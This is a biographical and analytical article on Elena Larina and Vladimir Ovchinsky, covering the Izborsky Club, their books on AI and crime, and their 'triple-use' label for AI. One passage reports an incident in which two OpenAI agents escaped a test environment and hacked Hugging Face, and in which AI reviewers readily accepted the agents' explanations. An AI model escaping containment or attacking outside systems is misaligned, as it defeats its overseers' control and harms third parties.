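# Elena Larina: Career and Writing with Vladimir Ovchinsky

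## Larina's career in competitive intelligence and her link to the Izborsky Club

Elena Larina (Елена Ларина) is a Russian analyst of business and competitive intelligence. She is best known for the books and articles she has written with Vladimir Ovchinsky, a criminologist and retired police general. Other scholars cite the pair particularly for the idea that artificial intelligence is a "triple-use" technology, with civil, military and criminal uses.

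There are few public sources on Larina. Her field and co-author are clear enough, but her employment history is not. It is unconfirmed whether she ran or worked for a firm called Khadviser (Хадвайзер). The posts she held and their dates are also unconfirmed. Because her name is common in Russia, a company record naming "Elena Larina" is weak evidence unless another detail, such as the line of business or a link to Ovchinsky, suggests it refers to her.

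### What competitive intelligence is

Competitive intelligence is the lawful collection and analysis of information about rivals and markets to support business decisions. The Russian word for intelligence, *razvedka*, also means military reconnaissance, and the trade has a related reputation problem. Бизнес-разведка ("Business Intelligence"), a Russian digest for practitioners, ran one article on whether the work is spying or market research, and another in the same issue on why people dislike it.

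Competitive intelligence borders on industrial espionage and market research but is distinct from both. Industrial espionage goes after a rival's secrets by unlawful means such as theft, bribery or hacking. Market research is mostly about customers, such as how many there are, what they want and what they would pay. A competitive intelligence analyst is more likely to try to work out what a particular rival is about to do. State intelligence services work for a government, and their own country's law may allow them to use secret methods for which a company analyst would be prosecuted.

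For example, a rival that starts to advertise jobs in a region where it has never traded is probably preparing to expand there, and if it is looking for developers, it may be working on a new product. Kalie Moor, a business blogger, makes both points in a column retold in Бизнес-разведка. Another contributor adds that job advertisements also show a company's structure, the rough size of its departments and what it pays. All of this is public, but an analyst who bribed one of the new developers for the unreleased design would be committing espionage.

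The harder cases lie in between, and two authors writing for the law firm Orrick discuss several of them in the same digest. Buying a competitor's product to take it apart is lawful in principle. But if the seller requires a signed contract, the buyer has to keep to its restrictions, and a buyer who signs under an invented identity risks prosecution for fraud. At a trade show, an analyst may look at a rival's stand, but one who gives its staff a false name can be accused of trying to steal confidential information, an accusation the two authors consider fair. They find searching through a competitor's discarded papers harder to judge. The competitor has been careless, but that does not clear the person who takes advantage. In most of these cases, lawfulness depends much more on how the analyst got the information than on what it was.

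Practitioners divide their material into primary sources (people they talk to) and secondary sources (anything already published or posted). One blogger quoted in Бизнес-разведка regrets that secondary sources are crowding out primary ones, since published material mostly reflects the past and present, while a conversation can point to what is coming. By the blogger's estimate, a project requires approaching 10 or 20 people, of whom two or three agree to talk, and only one in five or even one in ten of those has anything useful to offer. That works out to less than one useful interview per project. These figures are one practitioner's rules of thumb, not survey data, but they suggest why so much of the work is now done on a screen.

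Ideally, competitive intelligence gives a company early warning. Martin Toner (the spelling is transliterated from the Russian), a partner at the consultancy Bain & Company, cites Aurizon, Australia's largest rail freight company. Its market intelligence unit follows the coal industry and the other sectors whose goods Aurizon carries, and the company has planned how it will respond when the signals change. Managers may not listen to such warnings, however. The digest's editors report a Fortune Knowledge Group poll in which 62% of executives trusted their intuition over facts and deep analysis.

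### The Izborsky Club and Zavtra

Larina's name also comes up in connection with the Izborsky Club, a Russian conservative think tank. A group of intellectuals founded it in September 2012, as the village of Izborsk, near the Estonian border, celebrated its 1,150th anniversary. They elected the novelist Alexander Prokhanov as chairman, and Andrey Turchak, the governor of the surrounding Pskov region, supported it.

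In *Принципы и противоречия Изборской доктрины* ("Principles and Contradictions of the Izborsk Doctrine"), Korneychuk (2018) places the club's creation just after mass opposition protests in Russia and describes it as an intellectual centre with close ties to the state. In *The Izborsky Club, or the New Conservative Avant‐Garde in Russia*, Laruelle (2016) treats it as a symbol of the ideological hardening of Vladimir Putin's third presidential term. She argues that a large group of self-described nationalists and anti-liberals had never before come together in a single structure to influence the authorities.

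The club's founders wanted to reconcile the "reds", who look back to the Soviet Union, with the "whites", who look back to the Orthodox monarchy. The two camps had been enemies since the Russian Civil War. In the Ulyanovsk Declaration of January 2013, the club called on them to combine Soviet social justice with the Christian spirituality of the older tradition and form an "imperial front" against liberal globalisation. In *Club Izborskij*, a doctoral thesis for the universities of Florence and Turin, Stambazzi also describes the members' outlook as Eurasianist, by which he means hostile to liberalism at home and to the United States and its Atlantic allies abroad.

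Dolgina (2025) concludes that the club's most influential authors share a vocabulary but no deep consensus on Russian identity. In *В поисках консенсуса* ("In Search of Consensus"), Dolgina analysed 64 of their reports, covering 2012 to 2021. Nearly all the authors drew the boundaries of their community wider than the present Russian Federation, including parts of the former empire and the Soviet Union, but beyond that they differed. Some wrote of a Russian civilisation formed over centuries. The writer Maxim Kalashnikov thought a new civilisation still had to be built, with Russia in the lead, and others wrote of an ordinary modern state and its citizens.

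The club's influence is just as hard to establish. Stambazzi documents its members' contacts in the presidential administration, parliament, the government, the army and the Orthodox hierarchy. In 2015 the club received a presidential grant of 10 million roubles. Stambazzi calls it a "group of influence", meaning that it wants certain policies adopted but does not seek office. He concedes that it is extremely difficult to show that the club caused any given policy, so he studies the conditions under which it could have had an effect. He thinks it had its greatest successes in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, but his account of that episode ends with the club's marginalisation. Laruelle describes Russian think tanks of this sort as offering a range of ideological "products", which the authorities can sample, make official or reject. On that reading, a text from the club's circle is a bid for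 official attention rather than a statement of official policy.

Prokhanov edits the newspaper Zavtra ("Tomorrow"), which also has a website. It combines ultranationalism with hostility to capitalism, and scholars commonly place it on the extreme right. Stambazzi describes club members publishing their views daily on the club's own site, weekly in Zavtra and monthly in the club's journal, as well as in many books. The journal's print run is only about 1,200 copies, so the newspaper and the websites presumably matter more for reaching the public. Zavtra and the club share a leader and many themes, but they are separate institutions, and writing for Zavtra does not make someone a member of the club.

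### Vladimir Ovchinsky

Zavtra publishes articles by Ovchinsky, a member of the club. His career is far better documented than Larina's. He was born in Moscow in 1955, the son of a professor, and graduated with honours in 1976 from the Omsk Academy of the Ministry of Internal Affairs (MVD), the ministry that runs Russia's police. He spent ten years in the Moscow region's police, then did research at the ministry's national research institute from 1986 to 1992. He holds the Russian higher doctorate in law.

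Ovchinsky held his most senior posts in the second half of the 1990s. He was an assistant to the interior minister from 1995 to 1997 and headed Russia's Interpol bureau from 1997 to 1999. The bureau, part of the interior ministry, handles the country's role in international police cooperation against ordinary crime. The Soviet Union had joined Interpol only in September 1990, and a presidential decree had given the bureau its legal framework in July 1996, about a year before Ovchinsky took over.

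After that he left police work but continued to work on the subject of crime. He was a journalist at the newspaper Moskovskiye Novosti from 1999 to 2001, then vice-president of SUAL, an aluminium company, for about a year. From 2004 to 2011 he was an adviser to the chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court. He has also advised the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, and belongs to the Council for Foreign and Defense Policy and the Izborsky Club.

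By the early 2010s Ovchinsky was a regular commentator in the press. *Владимир Овчинский*, his author page on the Russian news and opinion site Особая буква, describes him as a criminologist and vice-president of the Union of Criminalists and Criminologists. His bylines there, from December 2011 to March 2012, also identify him as a retired MVD major-general. In those months he commented on a gunman's death in a police siege in Toulouse, official claims of success against militants in the North Caucasus, and a doubling of recorded crimes against Russian police officers.

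### Larina's standing in the club

Larina's strongest link to the Izborsky Club is her co-author Ovchinsky, who is a member. Her own status in the club is unconfirmed, as is the date of any connection.

Larina could be linked to the Izborsky Club in several ways, because people belong to it to different degrees. Stambazzi distinguishes "permanent members" from "experts", and places the former Moldovan president Igor Dodon among the experts. Dolgina reports that Laruelle describes the club as six concentric circles of influence. The founders are in the innermost circle, followed by the leading ideologists and opinion-makers, and then by the journalists and essayists who are permanent members. Three looser circles lie outside these.

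Dolgina took her fifteen authors from the inner three circles, and her list includes neither Larina nor Ovchinsky. Ovchinsky is a member, so Larina's absence does not rule out her membership. At most, the omissions suggest that neither of them belongs to the small group who write the club's doctrine.

Her byline on the club's website would not show whether she is a member either. The site carries interviews, fiction and reprinted articles as well as the club's own reports, so a text by Larina there could be a member's contribution, an invited expert's or a reprint. Better evidence would be a dated membership list, or an author's note that states her role and is clearly about this Elena Larina. Even then, membership alone would be a poor guide to her views, because Dolgina found that the core authors agreed on little.

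## The books and articles written with Vladimir Ovchinsky

In 2018 the Moscow publisher Книжный мир ("Book World") published Larina and Ovchinsky's 416-page book on artificial intelligence and crime, and in 2019 it published their shorter book on AI and the law. They probably began working together before 2018, given the first book's length, but the start date is unconfirmed.

Three scholars in Irkutsk, Sukhodolov, Bychkov and Bychkova, cite both books by page number in *Criminal Policy for Crimes Committed Using Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2020). Their citations partly show what the books contain and how other researchers use them.

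### Two books on artificial intelligence

The 2018 book, *Искусственный интеллект. Большие данные. Преступность* ("Artificial Intelligence. Big Data. Crime"), includes drug smuggling by drone among its examples (p. 37). As Sukhodolov and colleagues retell it, Mexican cartels send their goods into the United States on drones with GPS coordinates entered in advance, so they need no courier or operator. This leaves the police with fewer people to arrest and question. It is a rather weak example of AI, though, because an ordinary autopilot can fly to stored coordinates without learning anything.

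The description of AI as a triple-use technology is on page 374, close to the end of the book.

The 2019 book is *Искусственный интеллект. Этика и право. Судья с искусственным интеллектом* ("Artificial Intelligence. Ethics and Law. A Judge with Artificial Intelligence"). At 192 pages, it is less than half as long as the first. It is partly about who should be held responsible for harm done by a machine that acts without direct human control. Criminal cases normally depend on finding a person at fault. That person is hard to identify if a program picked up a harmful behaviour after its developer released it and its owner never asked for it.

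Pages 174 and 175 cover at least three answers. One is to give AI a legal status like that of animals. Another borrows from the Roman law of slavery, under which the owner was liable for damage that a slave caused. The third, from American jurists whom Sukhodolov and colleagues do not name, is to treat an AI system as an employee and register it as a legal entity. The owner would remain responsible, but the system could also have to compensate the victim, apparently even by being handed over.

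If a delivery robot injured a pedestrian, the pedestrian could claim against the owner under the Roman model. The American model would also allow a claim against the robot's own registered entity, and the pedestrian might end up owning the robot. The difference would matter most if the owner were bankrupt or had disappeared. Otherwise the proposals are more similar than they sound, because Roman law also let an owner give the victim the slave or animal that had caused the harm instead of paying.

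All of these are mainly rules about compensation, so they don't fit criminal law well. A court can order an owner to pay for damage without finding them at fault, but it cannot normally send someone to prison on that basis. Sukhodolov and colleagues, who are writing about criminal policy, would instead divide responsibility among the people who develop and use the technology. They would also make more use of "innocent harm", a rule already in Article 28 of Russia's Criminal Code. Under it, a person is not guilty if they did not realise that an act was dangerous and could not have realised it in the circumstances. The rule also covers people who did not foresee the harmful consequences, if they had no duty to foresee them or could not have done so.

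Sukhodolov and colleagues take up an idea from the 2019 book that Larina and Ovchinsky call a move from "law as text" to "law as code". Legislatures now write rules in words, which officials and judges interpret. Under law as code, the legislature would also set requirements for algorithms. The statute would describe a procedure in writing, programmers would turn that description into software, and a technology platform would apply the rule automatically. A fixed fine for a late tax return would be easy to automate, since the software needs only two dates and an amount. Sukhodolov and colleagues write that the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are preparing for a gradual transition to law as code, but name no statute or pilot project that shows how far it has gone.

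The three scholars recommend both innocent harm and law as code, but the two are hard to reconcile. Whether someone "could have foreseen" a danger depends on what they knew, how experienced they were and what else was happening at the time. Judges decide this case by case, and it is hard to see how a programmer could write the answer in advance. Law as code seems much more workable for taxes, licences and benefits than for criminal guilt.

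Sukhodolov and colleagues cite the two books six times, mostly for facts or for proposals that may have started with someone else. The report about the cartels must have come from police, officials or journalists, and the employee model comes from the American jurists. Larina and Ovchinsky may name their own sources in the book, but a reader of the later article sees only "Larina, Ovchinsky" and a page number. Russian legal scholars therefore seem to have used the books partly as a digest of foreign material. Such a digest is useful, but it means that a citation of the pair is poor evidence that they originated the idea.

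### Ovchinsky's articles in Zavtra

Apart from the books, there is no confirmed text by both Larina and Ovchinsky, whether in a scholarly journal, the Izborsky Club's outlets or Zavtra. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since legal scholars are more likely to list a book than a newspaper column. Three articles about AI that Zavtra's website published in September and October 2026 bear only Ovchinsky's name and largely relay pieces from American newspapers.

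The first, *ИИ стал умнее людей?* ("Has AI Become Smarter Than People?"), appeared on 9 September in the site's Переводы ("Translations") section. It combines two reports of 3 September, from the Washington Post and the New York Times. In the Post's report, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, presents the company's new model, Astra. Brockman thinks it meets OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Ovchinsky keeps the Post's qualifications, including that some leaders in the field think such systems are still far off and others find the concept useless.

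After a question in bold type about how OpenAI will control its AGI, the article turns to the Times. In July 2026 OpenAI had disclosed that two of its most powerful systems had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company at the centre of open-source AI development. OpenAI let three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigate, and METR published a 91-page report. The Times focused on the limits of the inquiry. OpenAI confined it to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the whole episode had lasted two months. The researchers could read the agents' logs only at OpenAI's headquarters, where they spent six days. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they used AI to help read them, and found that it too readily accepted the agents' explanations.

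Ovchinsky wrote very little of the first thousand words or so. He seems to have supplied the headline, the lines that name the two newspapers and the question in the middle. He probably also added the italics, because newspapers rarely italicize whole sentences. They emphasize Brockman's claim about Astra, the incident's importance for regulation, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed American law that would allow dangerous models to be shut down. The pairing of the two reports also shows that the company announcing AGI had recently lost control of its own agents, but Ovchinsky leaves the reader to draw that conclusion and includes a statement from OpenAI defending its cooperation with the researchers.

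The translation is literal and sometimes wrong. In the Russian text, Astra is designed to work with computers in almost the same way as with people, but the original presumably said that it uses computers much as people do. Another sentence reads as if the agents went two months without learning what they themselves were doing, when it was surely OpenAI that did not know. The English originals are a safer source for details.

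Ovchinsky used a report by Vivian Wang of the New York Times from Beijing and Shenzhen for the second article, *Как Си Цзиньпин планирует завоевать будущее* ("How Xi Jinping Plans to Conquer the Future"), published on 26 September. Wang traces China's AI policy to a speech that Xi gave to leading scientists in 2014. Xi told them that China should be the leading producer of robots, not just the largest buyer. Pan Yunhe, a senior engineer, then organised a group to work on a long-term strategy, and parts of the 2017 national AI plan closely followed the wording of one of his papers. Wang also cites economists' estimates that state funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. American private investors put in $285 billion in 2025 alone.

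It is difficult to tell where Wang's text ends. Ovchinsky opens a quotation mark at the start of the report and closes it two paragraphs later, but the narrative continues in the same voice, with interviews and details that can only be Wang's. The Russian version keeps Wang's points about surveillance and about workers losing their jobs to AI, so Ovchinsky does not turn the report into simple praise of China. One italicized passage includes the fact that the authorities have forbidden some leading AI entrepreneurs to leave the country.

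The third article, *ИИ с думой о будущем* ("AI with a Thought for the Future", 28 October), relays a New York Times essay by Linda Kinstler. Kinstler argues that the heads of technology companies are competing for the right to predict the future, which is a form of power. Each claims special knowledge of what is coming and treats the spread of AI as settled. She draws on the British philosopher Jonathan White, who sees an open future as a resource that democracy needs, because people must be able to imagine unlikely alternatives and fight for them. The abolitionists, for instance, had to believe in a world without slavery before they could work for one.

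This is an odd essay to find in Zavtra. Its suspicion of Silicon Valley suits a newspaper hostile to capitalism, but Kinstler's suspicion comes from concern for liberal democracy, which the paper and its circle mostly oppose. So the choice of article is not good evidence that Ovchinsky shares its argument. He may have liked the conclusion and cared little for the premises, or thought that Russian readers should know what Americans were discussing.

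The third article is also easier than the others to mistake for Ovchinsky's own work. It appeared under "Author's blog" instead of "Translations", although most of its first thousand words are Kinstler's. It quotes a historian, Nils Gilman, as having "told me" something. The "me" is Kinstler, but the sentence doesn't make that clear, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that Ovchinsky had interviewed Gilman.

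Ovchinsky works fast. The articles came out six, three and two days after the newspaper pieces they relay. The quick turnaround is useful to Russian readers who do not follow the American press, but it leaves little time for checking or analysis.

### Who wrote what

Either Larina or Ovchinsky could have written the passages in their joint books that retell foreign reports. Their careers might suggest that Larina, a competitive intelligence analyst, gathered the foreign material, while Ovchinsky, a retired police general, wrote about crime and law. But Ovchinsky also collects and retells foreign reports under his own name in his Zavtra articles. The articles don't prove that he gathered such material for the books, since he wrote them for a newspaper about seven years after the second book.

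The order of the names doesn't show whether Larina or Ovchinsky contributed more. Larina comes first in Sukhodolov and colleagues' reference list, but her name also comes first alphabetically, in both Russian and English. In the body of the same article, they write "V.S. Ovchinsky and E.S. Larina" when they explain law as code.

A preface that assigns the chapters, or an interview in which either author describes how they worked, would be better evidence of who wrote what. Something Larina wrote alone would also help, particularly if it predated the books and already contained one of their arguments. There is no confirmed solo text or interview of this kind. For now, nothing in either book can be credited to Larina or Ovchinsky individually.

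The 2019 book is the latest confirmed work credited to Larina. The bylines of autumn 2026 do not mean that the partnership has ended, because retelling a newspaper report takes only one person, and two people who write books together have no particular reason to sign each other's columns.

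## The description of artificial intelligence as a triple-use technology

Larina and Ovchinsky's best-known idea is that artificial intelligence has civil, military and criminal uses. Sukhodolov and colleagues mention it in one sentence near the start of their 2020 article, citing the pair's 2018 book. They paraphrase the book, writing only that AI "is considered" a triple-use technology, so it is unclear whether Larina and Ovchinsky coined the term or took it from the foreign material they often retell.

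### The argument behind the label

Sukhodolov and colleagues do not explain the label, so any account of their reasoning is a reconstruction. It probably starts with AI's wide range of uses, since software that plans a delivery route can also plan a smuggling route. Criminals must also be able to obtain the technology, which the book's example of cartels with pre-programmed drones may be meant to show. Criminal use must also be common or damaging enough to deserve its own category.

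The pair's conclusions for law are better documented, though they come from the 2019 book, which covers liability for autonomous machines and "law as code". Neither topic follows from the three uses. Liability for AI is difficult because the machines are autonomous, not because they have several uses. Knives also have civil, military and criminal uses, and they don't require a new theory of liability.

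There is less evidence on ethics and war. The title of the 2019 work includes the word "ethics", but the passages that Sukhodolov and colleagues cite from the work are about law. The only confirmed joint claim about war is that AI has military uses.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

In export law, a dual-use technology has both civil and military uses. Governments require licences for such goods because a buyer may order a machine for a factory and then make weapons with it. *Hacking the Future*, by the Russian think tank PIR Center, follows this usage in describing technologies intended for medicine, industry or ecology that the defence sector increasingly adopts.

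A third category, criminal use, is helpful because a drug cartel is neither an ordinary civilian customer nor an army. Rules meant to keep weapons technology away from hostile states may barely affect it. A smuggler, for example, can buy a drone in a shop without applying for an export licence.

Other writers on AI use "dual use" more broadly. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage and colleagues apply it to beneficial and harmful uses as well as civilian and military ones. Crime already falls under "harmful", so "triple" adds little beyond emphasis. It also leaves out harmful uses that are legal. A government that tracks peaceful protesters with facial recognition may be breaking none of its own laws, but many people would call this harmful. The label "military" also doesn't distinguish good uses from bad ones.

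In *Artificial Intelligence as a Dual-use Technology*, Ambrus (2020) asks whether the dual-use classification suits AI. She considers malware attacks as well as military uses, so her use of "dual" in effect includes Larina and Ovchinsky's criminal category. She thinks classical export controls might be counterproductive and suggests being more guarded about sharing critical information until people know the full range of what AI can do.

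### Whether crime is a kind of use

The main objection to the label is that crime describes what a person does and how the law judges it, not a kind of technology. A new law can make a use of face-swapping software criminal, for example, without any change to the software. Sukhodolov and colleagues describe FSGAN, a program that can swap any pair of faces without first training on them. They also report that Texas made political deepfakes a crime before the 2020 elections, punishable by up to a year in prison.

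The categories also overlap. A soldier who uses a drone to kill prisoners is both using it militarily and committing a crime. Hackers who work for a government may be doing their duty in their own country but face arrest in others. If one criminal user is enough to make a technology triple-use, then cars and telephones are triple-use too.

The best reply is that "military" doesn't describe a fixed property of a technology either. An export official has to consider who is buying the goods and what they are likely to do with them. On this reading, calling AI "triple-use" is a forecast that criminals will want it and gain enough from it that the police should prepare. How much criminals gain is a matter of degree, but it does separate AI from knives. A fraudster can use AI to write thousands of personal messages that lead people to a fake bank page, while a knife does little to increase the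 number of people a robber can rob.

The international police organisation INTERPOL and the United Nations' crime research institute UNICRI (2019) take a similar view without the label. They expect new crimes as AI and robotics spread, and want police forces to prepare for them and to use the same technologies against crime. So the forecast can help police planners even if "criminal" is a poor description of software. But planners would need to know how much a technology must help criminals to count as triple-use, and Sukhodolov and colleagues report no such threshold from the book.

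The reply also assumes that somebody has a criminal purpose. Yet nothing in Ovchinsky's September article in Zavtra suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to hack Hugging Face. The triple-use label sorts AI by its users' purposes, so it does not obviously cover harm that no user intended.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

The American company Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?". It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

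Exploiting a flaw means turning it into a working attack. A bank's security team might do this to its own systems to see which flaws to fix first. An intelligence agency might do it to a foreign ministry, and a criminal gang might do it to a hospital it hopes to extort. Much of the technical work is the same, so the triple-use description fits this case well, and better than export law's division into civilian and military uses, which has no separate category for criminal use.

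The triple-use label is less helpful for deciding what to do. Anthropic had to choose which organisations to trust, which can't be settled by listing three kinds of use. But the distinction between states and criminals affects how long a restriction is useful, because a powerful state may have its own skilled hackers and AI developers, while most gangs probably have to wait for a capable model to become public. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a model with this skill would have been due around November 2026 anyway, so defenders had months to get ahead if they used the time.

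Anthropic soon shifted from restricting access to the model to restricting its uses. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", Anthropic's November announcement, describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to the public. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

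This arrangement supports the objection, since Anthropic separates its customers by who they are and what they ask for, while the underlying technology stays the same. The initial restriction was closer to what Ambrus recommended in 2020.

### Use by Russian criminal-law scholars

The only confirmed scholarly use of the triple-use description is in Sukhodolov and colleagues' article. The three scholars mention it once, as background, and say nothing more about military uses. They discuss crimes such as phishing, drone attacks, faked images and the use of bots. They consider the Criminal Code's chapter on computer crime, which then had four articles, far too narrow, because AI can be a tool for crimes against people, property, the environment or the state.

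Larina and Ovchinsky are also among several scholars cited in the article's discussion of responsibility. Some of these scholars would recognise an AI system as an "electronic entity" with rights and duties. N. L. Denisov compares a learning system to a minor, because neither can judge harmful influences critically. A person who did not develop the system but taught it to do harm could then face liability modelled on the offence of drawing a minor into crime. Denisov would also hold the developer responsible for failing to guard against this.

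The American computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposes a simpler rule, under which an autonomous system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator. The rule would cover private, corporate and state systems, so the distinction between civil and military uses would matter little. Etzioni would also stop people from excusing themselves by saying that a system did something they could not understand or foresee. That is hard to reconcile with the defence of "innocent harm" that Sukhodolov and colleagues recommend.

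In *Artificial Intelligence and Problems of Ensuring Cyber Security*, Khisamova, Begishev and Sidorenko (2019) want the law to recognise AI as a "source of increased danger", a term that Russian civil law already applies to things like cars. The owner of such a source normally has to pay for the harm it causes even without being at fault. Unlike "triple-use", this label therefore indicates who should pay.

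Khisamova and colleagues do recognise the same mixture of uses. They cite a Professor Arkin, who develops military robots and acknowledges that criminals might use the results. Arkin has written algorithms to guide robots on the battlefield, including when to cease fire. Khisamova and colleagues think scientists are already working to reduce the obvious military risks, but the "peaceful" uses of AI are in a worse state. Their examples include a self-driving car that hit a woman in Arizona and a medical system that recommended dangerous cancer treatments. Neither is a crime in the ordinary sense, so a focus on criminals would miss both.

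Much of the Russian legal debate is about whether AI changes the crime or just the means of committing it. Antonova (2022) asks in the title of her article whether AI is the perpetrator of a crime or its instrument. *On the problem of artificial intelligence in criminal law*, by three authors at a Russian prison-service institute in Vologda, treats it mainly as a means. The paper proposes adding the use of a "high-tech method" to the Criminal Code's list of aggravating circumstances, which allow a court to punish an offence more severely. None of its 18 references is to Larina or Ovchinsky.

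Russian officials took up a similar idea in 2026. By the end of July the Investigative Committee, a federal agency that investigates serious crime, had drafted a bill with harsher penalties for crimes that involve AI, VPNs or proxy servers. The defence lawyer Andrei Knyazev told Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, that the bill might help, but that new police units and younger recruits would help more. He also noted that many of the offenders are abroad. In September the MVD proposed treating the use of AI as an aggravating circumstance in offences such as slander, unauthorised access to computer data and writing malware, the news site Nakanune.ru reported.

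These proposals fit the objection better than they fit the triple-use label. Slander is already a crime, and using a faked video would increase the penalty without creating a new offence. Ekaterina Torkunova, a professor at the Moscow diplomatic university MGIMO, would go further and add a separate offence to the Criminal Code for crimes that use AI, the legal news agency RAPSI reported on 25 November 2026. That would bring the law closer to treating criminal AI as a separate category. It would also raise the question of why an identical fraud should be a different crime when the fraudster writes the messages with AI.

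Alexander Volevodz, who heads MGIMO's criminal law department, and V. A. Shestak had argued in 2019 that new technologies do not necessarily need new rules, because existing legal concepts are flexible enough. Sukhodolov and colleagues fully agreed. In another report of 25 November, RAPSI quotes Volevodz as saying that AI can be the target of a crime as well as a means of preparing one. Triple use covers only the uses of AI, so it leaves out attacks on AI, such as corrupting a hospital's diagnostic system, which need not involve using AI.

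Little evidence suggests that the pair's work has shaped this debate. In January 2026, Rashitkhanov wrote in *Трансформация преступности под влиянием искусственного интеллекта* ("The Transformation of Crime under the Influence of Artificial Intelligence") that there were still too few studies of AI's effect on crime. Larina and Ovchinsky's book on the subject had come out more than seven years earlier. But scholars often open an article by calling for more research, so his complaint is only weak evidence that the book had limited influence.

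### The Russian debate on AI and war

Russian military writers have developed the second of the three uses in far more detail. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, analyse their articles from January 2014 to October 2024 and compare them with Chinese work. They find seven assumptions common in the Russian debate and cite neither Larina nor Ovchinsky. The pair's absence is weak evidence about their standing, because a criminology book could easily fall outside a Russian sample drawn mainly from military journals, with some security and foreign policy journals.

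Two of the assumptions are about command and robots. Older Russian command systems follow fixed rules and do not learn. Military writers hope AI will help commanders decide faster with incomplete information. They also expect autonomous robots to fight in groups and reduce casualties, but they think such robots will take 10 to 15 years to develop, and they usually dismiss the idea of humanoid "terminators".

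Russian writers also expect AI to change the balance of power. Some think it could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective, and many hope it will let Russia offset a stronger opponent's advantages fairly cheaply. They give great weight to information superiority, which includes knowing more than an opponent and manipulating them. They also link AI to nuclear deterrence and Russia's technological independence. Compared with their Chinese counterparts, Russian scholars see AI more as a threat than as an opportunity, and more as a new tool than as something that will transform war.

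Larina and Ovchinsky divide the uses of AI into three categories more sharply than this debate does. Military writers count propaganda, psychological pressure and other non-military means as part of conflict, even in peacetime, so they do not firmly separate civil and military uses. Organised crime is not among the seven assumptions, though the hope that AI will let a weaker side do a great deal of damage cheaply applies as much to a gang as to an army.

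As an intelligence analyst and a criminologist, Larina and Ovchinsky might have a good deal to add about criminal hackers who work for a government, but there is no confirmed joint text in which they do so.
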